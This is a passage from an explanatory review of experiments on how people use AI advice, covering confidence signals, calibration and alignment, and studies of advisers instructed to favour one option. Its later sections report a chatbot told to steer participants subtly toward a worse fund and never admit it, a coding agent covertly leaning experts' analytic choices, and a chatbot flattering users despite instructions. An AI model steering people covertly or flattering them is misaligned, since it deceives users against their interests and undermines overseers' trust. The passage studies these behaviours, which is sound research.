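Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch-point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first term covers trials where the user keeps their own answer, and the second covers trials where the user follows the AI and the AI is right. With c = 0.55, a = 0.66 and an AUC of 0.99, the user rejects about 93% of the AI's wrong answers and 4% of its right ones, and answers 82% of trials correctly.

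The last column below applies the formula to a person who is right 55% of the time, which was the participants' average accuracy before they saw the AI's answer. At an AUC of 0.50, the ideal user follows the AI every time.

| AI's accuracy | AUC | Participants before advice | Participants after advice | Ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
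| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

With the AI's accuracy held at 66%, a better signal raised final accuracy by 11 points. The fifth AI was wrong more often than the first three, but participants who used it did significantly better than those who used any of the three. They scored 21 points above their first answers and 23 points above the AI alone, whereas participants whose AI had an AUC of 0.50 beat that AI by one point. A researcher who picked the most accurate AI would have missed the fifth AI's benefit. The fifth group can slightly exceed the formula's figure because its members started at 57% and knew which trials they felt sure about.

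Each AI had only 21 to 23 users, so despite the tie at 78%, the real difference could be about five points in either direction. Participants also had unusually good conditions for learning what the AI's confidence meant, because they completed 100 similar trials and saw the correct answer after each. AIs as inaccurate as the fifth one may rarely have such a good signal. When Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of openly available language models on a reading test, accuracy and AUC correlated at 0.84.

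### Right and wrong advice on the same questions

Researchers often study how people respond to an AI's mistakes by comparing cases where it was right with cases where it was wrong. This comparison can mislead, because the cases an AI gets wrong may also be harder for people. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) avoided this problem by randomising whether the AI was right on each question.

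One study used seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which a wrong answer comes easily to mind. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In the first experiment, 121 people worked in a laboratory without an AI and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each question, hidden instructions randomly made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short rationale. This design let the researchers control when the chatbot erred while a real model worded the answers.

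Participants consulted the chatbot on a little over half of the questions. When they did, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time. Accuracy was:

- without the AI: 45.8%
- with an AI that was right on the question: 71.0%
- with an AI that was wrong on the question: 31.5%

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt the AI's answer with little scrutiny. But the 79.8% overstates how often the AI misled people, because those without it got 54% of questions wrong, probably often with the same tempting answers. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. Access to the AI also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

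Because Shaw and Nave tested both kinds of advice, it is possible to work out the net effect. If the AI is right on a share m of the questions, the expected accuracy is

71.0m + 31.5(1 − m).

With m = 0.5 this is about 51%, or 5 points better than with no AI. The gain from right advice and the loss from wrong advice cancel out at m = 0.36, so an AI that was right more often than that would have helped on balance. A test with only wrong advice would have found a loss of 14 points, and one with only right advice a gain of 25. Neither could show whether people are better off with the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues ran experiments using only questions that the AI got wrong, so their results show how much bad advice can hurt, but not whether access to an AI hurts overall.

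The formula is safest to use near the AI accuracy that participants experienced. At m = 0.9 it gives 67%, but people would probably follow an AI more readily after seeing it succeed nine times out of ten. That would increase both their gains from its right answers and their losses from its wrong ones.

The point at which the AI starts to help also depends on how well people do alone. In the third experiment, 450 people on Prolific had the AI on all questions but one. Some received money for right answers and learned after each question whether they were right. The others received neither. The AI was again wrong about half the time:

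| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Bonus and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The same AI helped the group that did badly without it but made no clear difference to the group that did well. Each person answered only one question without the AI, so the figures in the first column are uncertain by about six points either way.

### Varying the amount of help

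Most experiments compare decisions made with and without the AI, but Straitouri and colleagues varied how far the AI restricted players' choices in the forest-fire game. Players saw a map of 100 tiles and at each step chose one burning tile to put out, trying to save as much forest as possible. The AI scored every burning tile, and players could choose only tiles whose scores were close enough to the best.

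A setting called ε determined how close a tile's score had to be to the best score for the player to be able to choose it. Suppose that five tiles are burning and the AI scores them 1.00, 0.95, 0.85, 0.40 and 0, where 1 is the best and 0 the worst. With ε = 0.10, the player can choose between the first two tiles, and with ε = 0.20, the third becomes available. At ε = 0, only the AI's first choice is left, which corresponds to the AI playing alone. At ε = 1, all five are available, which corresponds to people playing alone. A small random boost to the scores of tiles other than the AI's first choice occasionally makes one available that would just have missed the limit, so the average result changes smoothly with ε.

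Straitouri and colleagues tested about 40 levels of ε, with 400 games at each. The 1,600 participants, recruited on Prolific, each played ten games at a mixture of levels. To decide which levels mattered most, the researchers first had 30 volunteers play 200 games without help. They then built simulated players that scored like the volunteers and ran them at 101 levels. The simulated players did best when ε was between 0 and 0.3, so the researchers tested that range in steps of 0.01 and the rest more coarsely.

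People did best at an ε of about 0.1, scoring 29.65% better than people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI. A study with a few widely spaced levels of ε could have missed this peak because it is close to one end of the scale. But the researchers chose the best setting and measured its advantage in the same data, which tends to exaggerate the advantage. The 29.65% advantage is too large for this to matter much, but confirming the 2.31% advantage requires a new sample at that setting. Players also moved between levels, so playing at one level may have affected their results at another.

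The study cost £5,280, or 33p a game. Straitouri and colleagues also propose a cheaper search that tests the midpoint of each half of the scale, drops any part that is clearly worse, splits what remains and repeats. When they ran it on the data they had collected, it came closer to the best setting than spreading the same number of games evenly across the scale did.

### The accuracy participants are told and the accuracy they meet

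Selecting cases changes the AI's accuracy, so researchers have to update any accuracy figure they show participants. In their staged experiment, Cohen and colleagues told participants that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. That figure would have been wrong for their later set of puzzles, where they fixed the AI's accuracy at 60%. Participants who believed it would have had good reason to follow the AI too often, and the researchers might have blamed them for overreliance.

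The AI's accuracy figure also depends on what counts as right. The augmented-reality study puts its simulated AI's accuracy at 75% because it counts each of the two middling suggestions as half right: (5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0) / 8 = 0.75. If only the best target counts, the accuracy is 5/8, or 62.5%. Researchers who tell participants the AI's accuracy should calculate it with the same rule they use to score the participants.

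Chance can also make the accuracy a participant sees differ from the AI's overall accuracy. If an AI is right 75% of the time and each participant gets 24 flights at random, the share it gets right will typically vary by about 9 percentage points between participants. For some people it will be right on two thirds of their flights, and for others on five sixths. The flight study avoids this by giving everyone the same 24 flights, with exactly six AI errors. Order still matters, because a participant who sees three of those errors in the first four flights may stop trusting the AI. Researchers should therefore vary the order between participants, as the augmented-reality study did.

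Participants who never learn the correct answers can judge the AI only by how often it agrees with them. In the flight study, the AI's answer would match an unaided participant's in 60% of decisions. Someone who trusted their own answers would conclude that the AI was 60% accurate, when it was 75% accurate. The researchers in the augmented-reality study gave participants neither feedback nor an accuracy figure, so that differences in trust would not obscure the effect of the displays they were comparing.

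Experiments can usefully ask participants at the end how often they think the AI was right. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) uses such estimates as an indirect measure of trust, citing earlier work in which people who underestimated a system's accuracy came to mistrust it. If participants in the flight study estimate the AI's accuracy at 60%, their reluctance to follow it may be a sensible response to a wrong belief. Telling them the true figure could then help more than presenting the advice differently.

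## Controlling how the AI's confidence fits the participant's

In the experiment with moving dots, people did better when the AI's confidence clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. But participants also have to combine the AI's confidence with their own. Both are estimates of the chance of the same outcome, such as a late flight. Confidence alignment is the degree to which the actual chance of that outcome rises as the two estimates rise together. The term does not refer to whether the AI shares the participant's goals.

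### Why calibration is not enough

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, proved that even a perfectly calibrated AI can leave a sensible user unable to make the best decisions. As an invented example, suppose travellers decide whether to switch to another flight. Each traveller's confidence that the original flight will be late is low or high, and so is the AI's. The four combinations are equally common, and the flight is late this often:

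| | AI's confidence low | AI's confidence high |
|---|---|---|
| Person's confidence low | 20% | 60% |
| Person's confidence high | 50% | 55% |

An AI that displays 35% for "low" and 57.5% for "high" is perfectly calibrated here, because these are the averages of the two columns. The travellers' own confidence is also informative, since flights are late 40% of the time when it is low and 52.5% of the time when it is high. But when the AI's confidence is high, a delay is less likely if the traveller's confidence is high too. This could happen if travellers worry most about storms on routes where the airline has already allowed extra time.

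Suppose switching flights earns 3 points if the original flight is late and loses 4 if it isn't, while staying earns nothing. If p is the chance of a delay, switching earns an average of 3p − 4(1 − p) = 7p − 4 points, so it is better than staying only when p is above 4/7, or about 57%. The best rule is therefore to switch when the AI's confidence is high and the participant's is low, and to stay when both are high. Hardly any participants would think of this rule, since it means staying on a flight precisely because they too expect it to be late.

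Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person's decisions are monotone, meaning that higher confidence, whether the person's or the AI's, never makes the person less willing to switch. The best monotone rule in the example is to switch whenever the AI's confidence is high. It earns an average of 0.0125 points per decision, compared with 0.05 for the best rule of any kind.

That definition of rationality is open to dispute. A traveller who knew the four percentages would stay when both confidences were high, and would lose nothing. Misalignment therefore doesn't lower the best attainable performance, but it makes the best rule so odd that people are unlikely to discover it.

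Calibration can't prevent misalignment because it holds only on average across everyone who sees the same number. Even an AI that states the exact chance of a delay, given all the facts it has, can be misaligned with people who know something it doesn't. The misalignment is harmful only if the payoffs put the cut-off for switching between the two probabilities that are out of order. If a good switch gained as much as a bad one lost, the cut-off would be 50%, and switching whenever the AI's confidence is high would be as good as any other rule.

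### Measuring the misalignment

The two usual measures compare pairs of cells in such a table. In each pair, neither the AI's confidence a nor the person's confidence h is lower in the second cell than in the first, so the outcome should be at least as likely in the second. The maximum alignment error is the largest violation:

MAE = max [P(outcome | a, h) − P(outcome | a′, h′)], over all pairs with a ≤ a′ and h ≤ h′.

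The expected alignment error, or EAE, is the average violation over all N such pairs, with pairs in the right order counting as zero:

EAE = (1/N) × sum of max(0, P(outcome | a, h) − P(outcome | a′, h′)).

The example has nine pairs, four of which compare a cell with itself. Only one pair is out of order, the drop from 60% to 55% when the AI's confidence is high, so the maximum error is 0.05 and the expected error is 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. Expected errors are usually tiny because most pairs are in the right order. With four levels of personal confidence and 12 levels of AI confidence, there are 780 pairs.

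Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez also proved a limit on the damage. The best monotone rule falls short of the best possible rule by at most

MAE × [gain from a correct yes over a wrong no + 1.5 × gain from a correct no over a wrong yes].

In the example, this is 0.05 × (3 + 1.5 × 4) = 0.45 points per decision. The actual shortfall is 0.0375 points, a twelfth of that, so a large maximum error is a reason to investigate further but doesn't estimate how much participants lose.

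### Recalibrating for each level of confidence

The proposed remedy is multicalibration, which means calibrating the AI separately for each level of the participant's confidence. In the example, the AI would display 20% or 60% to travellers with low confidence and 50% or 55% to those with high confidence. Each number is then accurate for the people who see it. A traveller can also easily find the best rule, which is to switch whenever the number is above 57%.

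With multicalibration, the confidence the AI displays depends on the participant's, so participants have to answer before they see it, as in a staged reveal. Researchers also need extra people to judge cases with known outcomes, to estimate how often the outcome occurs at each combination of the participant's confidence and the AI's. The number of observations needed to guarantee that the error stays within a given limit grows with the number of confidence levels. With a fixed number of bins for the AI's confidence, halving that limit requires about four times as many observations.

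Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez first looked for evidence in 15,063 answers that other researchers had collected from 471 people in the United States. The participants judged which period a painting came from, whether a text was sarcastic, which city a photograph showed or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. People raised their own confidence more when the AI's was higher, whatever they had thought before. This fits the assumption that people's decisions are monotone.

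For each task, the researchers calculated how often a case with the outcome got higher confidence than a case without it. By this measure, people with the AI did better than people alone on all four tasks, but beat the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. The shortfall on the other tasks did not grow with misalignment, which weakens the apparent support for the theory. On the paintings, people with the AI scored 82.0% and the AI alone 86.7%. On the income task, where the expected alignment error was 20 times as large, they scored 79.9% and 80.0%. The four tasks also differ in many other ways, and the researchers called for an experiment that varies alignment within a single task.

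### A card game with adjustable alignment

Their card game was that experiment. In each of 24 rounds, the computer shows the participant 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black ones, then picks a card at random from the whole pile. The participant:

1. states a confidence from 0 to 100 that the picked card is red, and guesses its colour
2. sees the AI's confidence that the card is red
3. states a new confidence and makes a final guess
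4. sees the card, and wins or loses a point.

The AI's confidence takes 12 values, from 1/13 to 12/13, and each value occurs with two piles. One pile has more red cards than the AI's confidence implies and the other has fewer by the same number, so the AI is perfectly calibrated by design. At 8/13, for example, the screen shows 62%. If the two piles of 65 cards contain 44 and 36 red cards, the average is 40, which is 62% of 65.

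To change the alignment, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez left this AI alone and changed which cards participants saw. In one group, they biased the sample towards the AI's confidence. If the pile was redder than the AI implied, each black card was four times as likely to appear as each red one, and if it was less red, the odds were reversed. In another group they biased the sample the opposite way, away from the AI's confidence, and in a third they drew the cards fairly. With the two invented piles, participants would typically see this many red cards out of 21:

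| Sample | Pile with 44 reds (68%) | Pile with 36 reds (55%) |
|---|---|---|
| Biased towards the AI | 9 | 17 |
| Unbiased | 14 | 12 |
| Biased away from the AI | 18 | 6 |

With the first bias, odds of four to one move the sample well past the AI's confidence, although the researchers describe the bias as "towards" it. As a result, the redder pile looks less red than the other one. Participants are then more confident of red when red is less likely, while the AI displays 62% both times. The flight example shows the same kind of misalignment. In the other two groups, the redder pile also looks redder.

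A fourth group saw cards biased towards the AI, but played with a recalibrated AI. To recalibrate it, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez had another 302 people play with the same bias and the original AI. They sorted these rounds into four levels by the participant's first confidence, then split each level into five equal parts by the AI's confidence. The average share of red cards in each of the 20 parts became the AI's new confidence. Averaging the true share of red cards instead of the colour of the picked card removed a lot of noise, but researchers can do this only in a game.

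All 703 participants came from Prolific, and the four main groups had 99 to 102 people each before exclusions. Everyone read the same instructions, which said the AI saw the whole pile but might be wrong because of unknown errors. So they couldn't work out how much weight to give its number or whether their own cards were a fair sample. By the standard of Hullman and colleagues, the experiment can compare the groups but can't show that anyone relied on the AI too much or too little.

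### What happened in the four groups

| Group | Expected alignment error | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error | Accuracy of first guesses | Best possible from the cards seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased away from the AI | 0.00065 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 67.3% | 69.0% |
| Unbiased | 0.00030 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 68.1% | 73.9% |
| Biased towards the AI | 0.00693 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 66.2% | 68.6% |
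| Biased towards the AI, recalibrated | 0.00236 | 0.12 | 0.033 | 65.8% | 68.5% |

The bias changed alignment as intended. The results also show that alignment and calibration are different properties, because among the three groups with the original AI, the one with the worst alignment had the lowest measured calibration error.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez scored each guess by whether it matched the more common colour in the whole pile, so that the luck of which card the computer picked did not affect the comparison. They then calculated how often final guesses matched, separately for rounds where the first guess had not matched and rounds where it had. The first of these rates measures how often participants corrected themselves.

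| Comparison | First guess wrong | First guess right |
|---|---|---|
| The two better-aligned groups against the group biased towards the AI | at least +0.15 each | −0.01 and −0.02 |
| Recalibrated AI against the original AI, same bias | +0.02 | +0.02 |

The statistical evidence for the gap of at least 0.15 was very strong, with odds of more than 100 to 1 that the better-aligned groups corrected more wrong guesses. For the recalibrated AI, the odds were also above 100 to 1 when the first guess was right, but only 2.6 to 1 when it was wrong.

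The 0.15 applies only to rounds that started with a wrong guess, so it isn't directly comparable to the 0.02. If these are a quarter of all rounds, better alignment raises the overall matching rate by 0.25 × 0.15 − 0.75 × 0.01, or 3 percentage points, and recalibration raises it by 2. The gain in wins is smaller, because changing a guess from black to red in a pile that is 60% red raises the chance of winning only from 40% to 60%. Three more matching guesses in 100 rounds therefore add only 0.6 wins on average.

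### Whether alignment caused the gap

Biasing the cards changed what participants knew as well as how well their confidence fitted the AI's. Someone who made the best use of the unbiased cards would have been right 73.9% of the time, about 5 percentage points more than someone who made the best use of cards biased towards the AI. A difference between these two groups could therefore come from better alignment, better information or both.

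The group biased away from the AI provides a fairer comparison, because its cards were almost exactly as informative as those biased towards the AI (69.0% against 68.6%). Its participants also corrected more of their wrong guesses, by at least 0.15, and the small difference in how informative the cards were can't explain that.

The bias misled participants in different numbers of rounds, and comparing only rounds with the same kind of first guess was meant to deal with this remaining problem. But the bias also determined which rounds began with a wrong guess. Suppose the AI displays 54%, favouring red, for a pile with 31 red cards and 34 black ones. If the cards are biased towards the AI, about 16 of the 21 visible cards are red, so the participant wrongly guesses red and the AI's advice can't correct the mistake. If the cards are biased away from the AI, only about 5 of the visible cards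 are red, so the participant correctly guesses black and the AI's advice favours the wrong colour.

This follows from the rules of the game. When cards biased away from the AI mislead a participant about the majority colour, the AI always favours the right colour. When cards biased towards the AI mislead a participant, the AI sometimes favours the wrong colour too. The correction rates would therefore differ even if everyone responded to advice in the same way. As this predicts, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez found more disagreements between first guess and AI in the better-aligned groups, both where the AI helped and where it misled. Much of the apparent effect of alignment may therefore come from how often the AI makes the same mistakes as the participant.

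Rounds that begin with a wrong guess can also differ in how sure the participant was. In the visual puzzles that Cohen and colleagues used, each extra point of confidence on the five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer. Someone who would switch half the time would switch only 37% of the time if they were one point more confident. The analysis was exploratory and the task was different, but the result suggests that researchers should match rounds on confidence as well as on whether the first guess was right. Matching on confidence might widen the gap in the card game. With the invented piles at 62%, the misleading sample has 15 black cards out of 21 when biased away from the AI and 12 when biased towards it, so participants in the better-aligned group would have been surer of their wrong guesses.

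The cleanest test compares the original AI with the recalibrated one, because both groups saw cards drawn in the same way and only the AI's numbers differed. The effect on the correction rate was 0.02. Recalibration lowered the maximum alignment error from 0.20 to 0.12, more than half the way to the level of either better-aligned group. If alignment alone had produced the gap of 0.15 and its effect were roughly proportional, recalibration should have raised the correction rate by at least 0.08. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the biased cards.

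Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez expect a larger gain from finer bins or more calibration data, which is possible but untested. Even the 0.02 gain may not be due to alignment alone, because recalibration builds the participant's own confidence into the AI's number. A participant who copied the recalibrated AI would be using the AI's information as well as their own, so recalibration also improved the AI's advice.

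The theory explains less of the result than it first appears to. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated how well participants could have done with the best monotone rule and found hardly any difference between the groups, although the accuracy of participants' actual final guesses differed more. This is probably because wrong guesses counted equally whichever colour was guessed, which puts the cut-off at 50%. When the AI displays 85% and both piles are mostly red, misalignment does not hurt a monotone player, who should guess red for either pile. A version of the game that penalized wrong guesses of red more heavily would move the cut-off and test the theory on other piles.

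No group played without the AI, so the experiment can't show whether a misaligned AI is better or worse than none. Participants' first guesses are only a partial substitute because, as in any staged reveal, a second look can change a guess even without the AI's advice. Researchers who repeat the study should add an unaided group for each way of drawing the cards, and have it guess twice. To isolate the effect of alignment, they should show all the AI-assisted groups the same cards, vary only the AI's numbers, and check that copying the AI would score equally well in each group.

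### Whether alignment makes an AI easier to learn

Participants had only 24 rounds to learn when to trust the AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly anyone could learn the best rule from repeated decisions. It measures regret, the total payoff lost compared with someone who knew the best rule from the start.

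Without alignment, a learner may have to work out the best decision separately for every combination of the two confidences. With four levels for the person and 12 for the AI, that makes 48 combinations. In the worst case, regret grows at least in proportion to

√(levels of the person's confidence × levels of the AI's confidence × number of decisions).

With perfect alignment, the learner needs only one cut-off for each level of the person's confidence, or four in total. If someone who feels unsure should guess red when the AI displays 60%, they should also guess red at 70%, so the learner can learn about many combinations from a single round. The authors found a learning method whose regret is at most proportional to √(levels of the person's confidence × T log T), where T is the number of decisions. Giving the AI four times as many confidence levels doubles the first limit but leaves this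 one unchanged.

These limits describe how regret grows but don't predict how many rounds a person would need. To test the idea when alignment is imperfect, Corvelo Benz and colleagues replayed existing data to learning algorithms 100 times, in random order. The data came from the card game and from the same 15,063 answers about paintings, sarcasm, cities and incomes. Algorithms that looked for a cut-off had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately in all four groups of the card game and in three of the four other tasks. The exception was the income task, where the outcome did not reliably become more likely as the AI's confidence rose.

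The cut-off method worked even in the badly aligned card group because it requires a weaker condition than full alignment. Among people with the same level of confidence, the outcome only has to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises. The method still works if the outcome becomes less likely as the person's confidence rises, which the biased cards caused. Researchers who want participants to learn from experience should therefore check this weaker condition first.

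This follow-up used algorithms instead of people, so it shows what a learner could do, not what participants do. The algorithms went through about 2,000 rounds in each card group, pooled from some 80 to 90 people, whereas each person had played only 24. The learner also has to see the outcome whatever it decides. Card players see it either way, but a bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A direct test would give people several hundred rounds with either a well-aligned or a badly aligned AI and compare how quickly their decisions improve.

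### Estimating alignment from real cases

With real cases, researchers have to estimate the chance of each outcome. As with utility, more answers about the same cases don't reduce the effect of luck. If everyone in the flight study first stated their own confidence, the assisted arm would provide 4,800 answers but still only 24 flights. If the AI's confidence was high for 12 of those flights, and one of the 12 had landed on time instead of late, the rate of delays at that level would fall by about 8 percentage points, more than the whole alignment error in the worked example. Drawing each participant's 24 flights from a pool of 600 would be better, and would give eight first answers per flight from the same 200 people.

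The maximum alignment error also depends on how many levels of confidence researchers use. In the income task, it was 0.30 when Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used three levels of personal confidence and eight of AI confidence. It was 0.67 when Corvelo Benz and colleagues used four and ten on the same answers, which covered only about 32 different cases. Finer levels leave less data for each pair of personal and AI confidence levels, and the maximum comes from whichever pair chance has distorted most. Researchers can limit this by fixing the levels in advance, finding the worst pair in one half of the cases and measuring its error in the other half.

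Published expected errors aren't always comparable either. The formula in the 2026 study divides by the number of cells rather than the number of pairs, which would change the flight example's 0.0056 to 0.0125. A study that reports an expected error should therefore also report the divisor, the number of levels and the number of different cases.

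## Testing advisers that favour one option

An AI's confidence can fit the participant's well even when its advice serves somebody else, such as the bank that runs it. Researchers use the word "alignment" both for how well the two confidence values fit together and for whose interests the advice serves. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses it in a third sense, for advisers whose decisions, reasons or both match a participant's values.

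A leaning adviser is an AI instructed to favour one option, whether or not that option is good for the participant. It argues for its option and can answer objections, unlike an AI that researchers have set up to make errors on particular questions.

### Randomising the lean

Some participants would choose the favoured option without any advice, so researchers flip a coin for each participant to decide whether the adviser favours option A or option B. They then calculate

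effect of the lean = share choosing A when the AI favours A − share choosing A when the AI favours B.

If the two shares are 70% and 40%, the effect is 30 percentage points. Any appeal A has of its own raises both shares, so it largely cancels out.

Some studies instead report how often participants chose the favoured option. In this example that is 70% in one group and 60% in the other, or 65% on average. If the adviser had no influence, the average would be 50%, so 65% corresponds to an effect of 2 × 65 − 100 = 30 points.

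The same design works when participants choose an amount. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) randomly gave participants one of two AI recommendations for a pension portfolio and measured how much of the difference between the recommendations appeared in their final choices. For example, if the recommendations were 80% and 40% in shares, and the two groups' final portfolios averaged 65% and 45%, half of the difference would have appeared. In the actual experiment, participants responded substantially to the advice, but it mainly changed how much risk they took and brought no robust improvement in risk-adjusted performance.

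### An experiment in which one fund was always worse

To measure harm, researchers need a favoured option that is sometimes clearly worse. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built such a choice from two invented index funds. Participants on Prolific set up a savings plan with six payments of 100 units of play money, worth 25p each time. They first decided how much of every payment to invest, from 15 to 100 units, and only then saw the fees of two providers whose funds followed the same index:

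- Provider A takes 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value.
- Provider B takes 6 units from each payment and 3% of the final value.

Someone who invests x units each time gets (x − 2) × 0.91 from provider A or (x − 6) × 0.97 from provider B, in both cases multiplied by the same index growth. A is better at 45 units (39.13 to 37.83) and B is better at 100 units (91.18 to 89.18), with the ranking changing at about 66.7 units. The better provider pays more whatever the index does, so a participant's attitude to risk cannot justify choosing the other. The investment was fixed before the advice was given, so the advice could not change which provider was better.

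The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, was given the amount and the fees. It promoted one provider, chosen at random. According to Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026), it was instructed to steer people subtly and never admit that it was committed to one provider. In other groups, participants took advice from a chatbot presented as their bank's, or from a person who earned £2.50 if the participant chose the promoted provider.

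Without advice, 63.7% of participants chose the better provider. With advice, the shares were:

| Adviser | Promoting the better provider | Promoting the worse provider | Effect of the lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrally presented chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay person on commission | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial professional on commission | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

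The final sample had 3,700 people, but only 2,300 chose a provider. The others played the human advisers or the bank. The group with professional advisers was small, so its figures are less certain.

The neutrally presented chatbot does more good than harm only if the provider it promotes is the better one in more than about 55% of cases, by the same calculation as for Shaw and Nave's chatbot. So a bank's chatbot that promoted the bank's own fund would help customers on average if that fund were usually the better one for them, and hurt them otherwise.

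The average of 63.7% combines two very different groups. When B was the better provider, 87.7% of unaided participants chose it, but when A was better, only 28.1% chose A. Greubel and colleagues suggest that many people simply chose the provider with the lower management fee, which was always B. Although most people chose correctly without help when B was better, the neutral chatbot lowered correct choices in that group to 48.4% when it promoted A.

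### Why disclosing the bank's interest changed nothing

Participants who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant was playing the bank and would receive a bonus that depended on their choice. Greubel and colleagues expected this to make them more sceptical, but their choices did not differ significantly from those of the neutral group.

The disclosure did not name the provider that earned the bank its bonus, so participants could not tell which way to correct the advice. A warning that gives the direction may work better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans discussed a mistaken belief about economic policy with ChatGPT. A short message that the AI was biased against the participant's party made ChatGPT less persuasive. Politics and fund fees differ in many ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.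 A direct test would randomise whether the bank's disclosure names the promoted fund.

Participants also had little money at stake. Averaged over the possible movements of the index, choosing the worse provider cost someone who invested 100 units about 6p, and it cost no participant more than about 9p. The experiment shows how readily people accept plausible advice when a mistake costs them pennies. They might resist such advice more when choosing their own pension, although real fees are often just as hard to compare.

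Greubel and colleagues randomised which option the chatbot favoured within each version, but ran the versions on different days. The 52.8-point effect therefore comes from a randomised comparison, while comparisons with the unaided group assume that similar people signed up each time. Adjusting for age, education, financial literacy and other traits changed the estimated gain from 23.6 to 21.6 points and the estimated harm from 29.3 to 30.2, so differences in those traits explain little of the gain or harm.

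### An experiment in which neither option was wrong

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), used the same coin-flip assignment in a study of expert work. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to estimate whether an advice programme had made a fictional cooperative's farms more productive. Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

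On the way they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them:

- measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare farms' adjusted levels of output or their changes over time
- assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms
- give every farm equal weight or weight farms by production.

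For each participant, a separate coin flip for each decision set which option the agent would favour, and a fifth flip set its lean on the final recommendation. Unlike the fund chatbot, the agent had to stay honest. It had hidden instructions not to falsify data and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a report on a German technology site.

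Participants chose the favoured option in 86% of the analytical decisions, an effect of 72 points. The direct effect on the final recommendation was only 17 points and could have arisen by chance (p = 0.069). But the options the agent favoured in the four earlier decisions were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations correctly, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The agent could therefore influence the final recommendation through the earlier decisions. The prediction analysis was exploratory, and Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their plan only after 17 participants had started.

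KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position first in 77% of the decisions, when many participants probably had no view yet, so the 86% doesn't measure how often it talked experts out of their views. In 39% of the decisions, participants neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But indifference doesn't fully explain the result, because participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed.

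When participants justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent, and more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A study that measured the AI's influence only by asking participants about it would have missed most of the effect.

### Influence and lost decision quality

Greubel and colleagues can count choosing the worse fund as a mistake because participants who chose it received less money than the other fund would have paid. The other experiment has no scoring rule that ranks the options, and a competent analyst could defend measuring yield per hectare, even if a participant chose it because the agent favoured it. The 86% therefore measures influence and can't show that anyone decided worse.

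Accepting the agent's suggestion may even have been sensible. If two methods are equally good, a participant loses nothing by using the suggested one and saves time. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, against 6% of those done with it. Unless analysts were randomly assigned to work with or without AI, some of that gap may reflect differences between them, but it shows why AI can have a large influence on analysts' choices even when their work is better.

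Harm from this kind of influence is more likely to appear across many analyses. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without an assigned lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If ten teams each followed the agent, they could reach the same conclusion and appear to have confirmed it independently. To test whether this lowers decision quality, researchers would have to score the combined judgement of several teams on a task where they know the programme's true effect.

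In *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, Lasser (2026) describes the task as relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral, and suggests that people are harder to influence when a decision matters more to them. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, which may also have made them more likely to follow the advice. The result may not apply to experts making an important decision in their own field.

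### Checking that the adviser did what it should

The coin flip determines which instruction the AI receives, but the AI may not follow it. Harari (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, examined 17,930 turns of conversation from a trial of a career-advice chatbot. The chatbot followed easily checked rules, such as a limit on reply length. But it praised participants in half of its turns despite an instruction not to flatter, and it almost never offered the gentle challenges it was told to give.

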